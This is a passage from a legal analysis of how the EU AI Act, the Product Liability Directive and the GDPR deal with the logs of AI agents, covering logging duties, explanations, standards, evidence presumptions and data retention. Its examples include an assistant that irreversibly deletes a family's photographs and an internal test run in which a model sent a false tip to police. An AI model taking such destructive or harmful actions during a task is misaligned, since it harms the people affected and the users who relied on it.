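Two European Union laws adopted in 2024 may help a claimant who has no second copy of the data like the one in *Benavides*. The AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to keep logs of certain systems. The new Product Liability Directive lets a court presume that a product was defective if its maker withholds evidence.

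### Which systems need a log

The logging duty covers only "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, or stand-alone systems for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, education, law enforcement and assessing people's creditworthiness. Buying parts for a factory is not on the list, so the Act's logging rules would not apply to Firm A's purchasing agent.

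Suppose a software company sells a bank an agent that assesses loan applications. The agent retrieves the applicant's payment history, calls a scoring tool and recommends a refusal, which a bank employee signs. Under the Act, the software company is the provider because it developed the system and put it on the market under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. A bank that built the agent for itself would be both provider and deployer.

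| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it, and investigate |
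| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to an affected person who asks |

Article 12 specifies little about what the log must contain. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes: spotting risks or major changes to the system, the provider's monitoring after the sale, and the deployer's monitoring of daily operation. Mahale, who wrote a specification for replayable records with the Act in mind, finds that none of these purposes requires recording the separate steps inside a system. A log of the time of each application, the recommendation and any software errors might therefore satisfy Article 12 without showing that the agent had read another customer's payment history.

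Article 12 could reasonably be read more broadly, because it also calls for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. An authority could hold that a credit system is not traceable unless its log shows which data it used. But the Act doesn't define traceability, and the provider is the first to judge whether its log is sufficient.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. It is the only kind of system for which lawmakers specified what the log must contain: at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Someone whom the police wrongly stopped could learn from such a log which image matched, which list it was compared with, and who confirmed the match.

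Agents create two further difficulties. The first is that the duty to keep logs covers only logs under a company's control. If the scoring tool in the loan example runs on a third company's servers, neither the bank nor the software company may have a record of what happened inside it. The second, raised in *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, is that many serious failures come from the way people and AI systems work together, for example from unclear delegation or weak oversight. A log of model and tool calls wouldn't show that the bank employee had signed the refusal without opening the file.

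### A right to an explanation before a duty to log

These duties do not all apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed most of the high-risk rules, which were due to start six days later. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

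| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Incident reports (Article 73) and the right to an explanation (Article 86) |
| 9 December 2026 | The Product Liability Directive, for products put on the market after that date |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging and log retention for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Logging and log retention for high-risk systems built into products |

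For sixteen months, then, people can ask for an explanation of a decision although no one has been required to keep the log that would support it. An applicant whom the bank refuses in January 2027 is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The bank could answer that the agent recommended a refusal because of late payments and that an employee agreed. If the agent had read the wrong person's file, the bank would be giving a wrong explanation in good faith, and the applicant would have no record to check it against.

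A log might not help the applicant as much as this suggests. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the decision, but not of how the system produced its output. The duty to explain also falls on the deployer, which may know little about the software it bought. Mahale accepts that the article does not require an account of individual steps, but objects that nobody can currently tell how far an explanation goes beyond the evidence for it.

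The incident rules have a similar weakness. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This preserves the software but does not create a log of what it did. The report also goes to a public authority, not to the person harmed.

A bank might even dispute that the right to an explanation applies yet. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the amended calendar postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, including the rules in Section 1 that classify systems as high-risk. If no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. But Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and lawmakers could have postponed it by name. Mahale treats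 the article as in force, which seems the better reading but is not certain.

Some applicants also have an older right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. In February 2025, in a case about the credit scorer Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. This explanation must reveal more about how the system works than the one Article 86 requires. However, a bank can often avoid this duty if an employee makes the decision and doesn't merely approve the score.

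### Two unfinished standards

The Act leaves technical detail to European standards, including the detail missing from Article 12. Once the European Commission has listed a standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Mahale found that the logging specification in the Commission's formal request for a standard is 32 words long and refers the standards bodies back to the Act by telling them to cover the elements of Article 12.

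CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are working on a logging standard for the EU's AI Act, prEN 18229-1. It relies on an international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970.

| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Logging in AI systems generally | Logging under the AI Act |
| Stage in June 2026 | Final draft | Public enquiry, which ran until 20 August |
| Forecast publication as a European standard | 14 June 2027 | 30 May 2027 |
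| How events are chosen | By risk | By risk and the three purposes of Article 12 |
| Who decides | The organisation, which must justify its criteria | The provider, which sets the level of traceability |

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour, with the technical foundations set at the international level and the link to EU law made at the European level. The forecast dates leave about six months before the logging duty starts.

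The public part of the international draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists many things that logs "can" include, among them inputs, outputs, decisions and the context in which the system ran, but it requires less. A log has to link events only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. Log entries can come from communication between a system and its components, which for an agent would cover tool calls. Organisations must also explain in writing how they chose which events to log, what privacy constraints they applied and what happens when the log is full. If tool arguments were missing from a log, an affected party who obtained that document could at least ask why.

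A summary of the same draft in *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, suggests that the information to be logged centres on errors. It lists error codes, failed operations, retries and escalation to a person, along with times and component identifiers. These fields would help an engineer find a crash, but an agent that reads the wrong customer's file or orders 500 units instead of 50 may produce no error.

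In the European draft, according to the sample published with CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, traceability under Article 12 means that the logs allow "a competent authority or provider" to verify that the system ran as the version sold and within its intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention the person affected. An agent can also pass both checks and still make a bad decision.

If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the draft requires the provider to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This would help people who suffer harm, because for injuries that appear slowly, it could mean keeping logs far longer than the Act's six months. The draft also treats events as possible links in a causal chain, but its examples are mostly changes in sensor readings, accuracy, security and data quality, not the steps of an agent's run.

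The final text may differ. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that delayed AI standards could skip the usual formal vote after a positive enquiry, with the comments held over for the next version. If the logging standard takes this route, objections that its log content is too thin could go unaddressed until the second edition. Publication on this schedule is possible, since the quality management standard was in force by 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. After publication, the Commission still reviews each standard before listing it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

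### How the Product Liability Directive treats evidence

The AI Act gives authorities powers over companies, but it doesn't give an injured person a claim for compensation. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 product liability law, covers such claims. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it treats the developer as the manufacturer. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

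Suppose an AI assistant permanently deletes ten years of photographs while tidying a family's computer, and the trace is on the servers of the company that makes the assistant. The directive would work roughly as follows.

1. The family presents enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible, such as the empty folders and the assistant's message that it had freed up space.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets.
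3. If the company fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.
4. The family still has to show that the defect caused the loss, but the court presumes this too if the damage is of a kind typical of the defect.

The company can rebut each presumption, for instance by showing that a member of the family emptied the folders. A court can also order the family to disclose evidence if the company shows that it needs that evidence.

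This removes much of the work of failure attribution. The family needs to show that the assistant was defective, but doesn't need to show which of its fifty steps was decisive. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the family can generally claim the whole amount from any of them. The companies can then dispute how much each should pay, and they would need each other's traces to do so.

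### When the trace is missing or unreadable

Much depends on the condition of the trace when the claim begins.

| Condition of the trace | What the directive offers the family |
|---|---|
| The company has it but withholds it | The court presumes a defect |
| The company hands over raw data that only its engineers can read | The court can require an easily understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate |
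| It contains only names and times | The court may presume a defect or a causal link because of the family's difficulties of proof |
| The company deleted it or never made it | The same, and in some cases a presumption based on a breach of logging rules |

The case in the top row is the simplest in law but may be difficult in practice. The family has to persuade the court that the company has relevant evidence, and if the assistant runs entirely in a data centre, there is no second source like the chip in *Benavides*. The company's documentation of what its software logs would then be valuable, because it could show that a trace should exist.

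Optional content capture in agent tracing matters most for the third row. A company that hands over a default trace has withheld nothing, so the presumption for non-disclosure doesn't apply. But the trace might show that the assistant called a deletion tool at 21:04 without showing which folder it was told to delete or why. In such cases, if proof is excessively difficult, particularly because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the directive requires the court to presume whichever of them the claimant couldn't prove. The preamble adds that a claimant in an AI case doesn't have to explain what makes the system hard to understand. Judges will still have to decide what "excessively" and "likely" mean for an agent, and different countries may decide differently.

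The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company can't be made to hand over a trace it never recorded. This seems to give manufacturers a reason to record little, but two things weaken that incentive. If the court applies the rule on excessive difficulty, a company without a trace has little to offer in rebuttal. The directive also presumes a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question. According to its preamble, such breaches include a lack of the means of logging required by law.

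That last rule connects the directive to the AI Act, but the postponement weakens that connection. Until December 2027, a loan or hiring system without logging doesn't breach Article 12, so a claimant cannot rely on the missing log as a breach. The household assistant is probably not high-risk, so Article 12 may never apply to it. Even where Article 12 applies, it may be enough that the product could log. The directive doesn't expressly settle the separate case of a company that built in logging and later deleted the entries. A judge would probably consider when the company learned of the claim.

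### Losses and claimants outside the directive

Firms A and B could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work. It does not cover purely economic losses, such as the cost of the 450 unwanted parts.

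| Case | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Family photographs deleted by an assistant | Yes | Private data; compensation may be limited to the cost of recovery |
| Injury from a defective AI medical device | Yes | Physical harm to a person |
| Order for 500 units | No | The claimant is a company, with an economic loss |
| Loan wrongly refused | No | Economic loss; discrimination alone is not enough either |
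| Intrusion at Hugging Face | No | The claimant is a company |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | No | The claimant is a public body, with no covered damage |

The loan applicant is perhaps the most surprising omission. The AI Act provides for an explanation when someone is refused a loan because of another person's file, but the applicant would have to seek compensation under other law, such as rules on data protection, discrimination or fault. The Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including through disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

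The directive applies mainly to manufacturers, but also to importers and certain others in the supply chain. A hotel that buys an agent to deal with guests is not a manufacturer merely because it runs the agent and holds the trace. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for that product.

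The directive also applies only to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so an assistant that went on sale in June 2026 stays under the older law unless someone substantially modifies it after that date. Member states had until the same date to write the directive into national law. A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on one private party towards another, so a family in a country that missed the deadline couldn't rely on its text against the company. Judges there would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they could, and national rules on disclosure vary a great deal.

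### Fuller logs and data protection

The GDPR, for good reasons, limits how far companies can close most of these gaps by recording everything and keeping it. A company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and may keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. People can ask the company to erase their data in many circumstances. The trace of a loan application might include details of the applicant's salary, divorce and illness, none of which is needed to find out whether a tool call succeeded. The same concern led OpenTelemetry to make content capture optional.

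The AI Act doesn't override these rules. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR allows long retention, but the company needs a reason for it. The periods that now apply are badly matched.

| Record or claim | Period |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's default logs for detecting abuse by business customers | Up to 30 days |
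| Logs of high-risk systems under the AI Act | At least six months |
| Time to sue under the Product Liability Directive | Three years from when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible |
| Technical documentation under the AI Act | Ten years |
| End of a manufacturer's liability under the directive | Normally ten years after the product went on the market; 25 for some slow-appearing injuries |

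An injured person could sue well within the time limit and find that the company had lawfully deleted the log two years earlier. The technical documentation would still exist, but it describes how the system was designed to work, not what it did on the day in question. Mahale would keep the logs for as long as the documentation, which would solve this problem but require storing every applicant's transcript for ten years. Mahale has not analysed how that would fit with the GDPR, and a data protection authority would probably ask why the successful applicants' transcripts were needed.

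The 30-day figure in the table comes from OpenAI's 2025 developer documentation, and some customers can arrange for the company to keep nothing. If an agent's operator has no trace, the only other record of what the model read and wrote is the model provider's copy, which may be deleted within weeks. OpenAI could not have found the Medicare run, nor Anthropic the false police tip, if the transcripts had been deleted after 30 days, but both were internal tests and the companies had kept the transcripts.

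Courts can suspend deletion, but their orders may cover more data than a case needs. In May 2025, a US judge in *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this overrode the choices of users who had nothing to do with the case. Its obligation to keep storing new conversations ended that September.

A narrower approach seems better than either extreme. An operator could keep the text of ordinary steps for a few weeks. It could keep the text of actions that affect other people, such as refusals, payments or deletions, for as long as those people can bring a claim. If the operator encrypts each event under a separate key, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do in their recorder, it can later make one event unreadable by destroying its key and leave the rest of the chain intact. Whether the remaining hash still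 counts as personal data is a question for lawyers, but it is safer to assume that it does if it was computed from a short value that an outsider could guess.

Under a part of the GDPR that has received less attention, a company may refuse to erase data that it needs to establish or defend a legal claim. A person can also require a company to keep data it no longer needs if the person needs it for a claim. The family could use this right to have the assistant's trace preserved before finding a lawyer. But the family would have to know in time that an agent was involved and which company held the trace, and the Philadelphia police knew neither until Anthropic told them.
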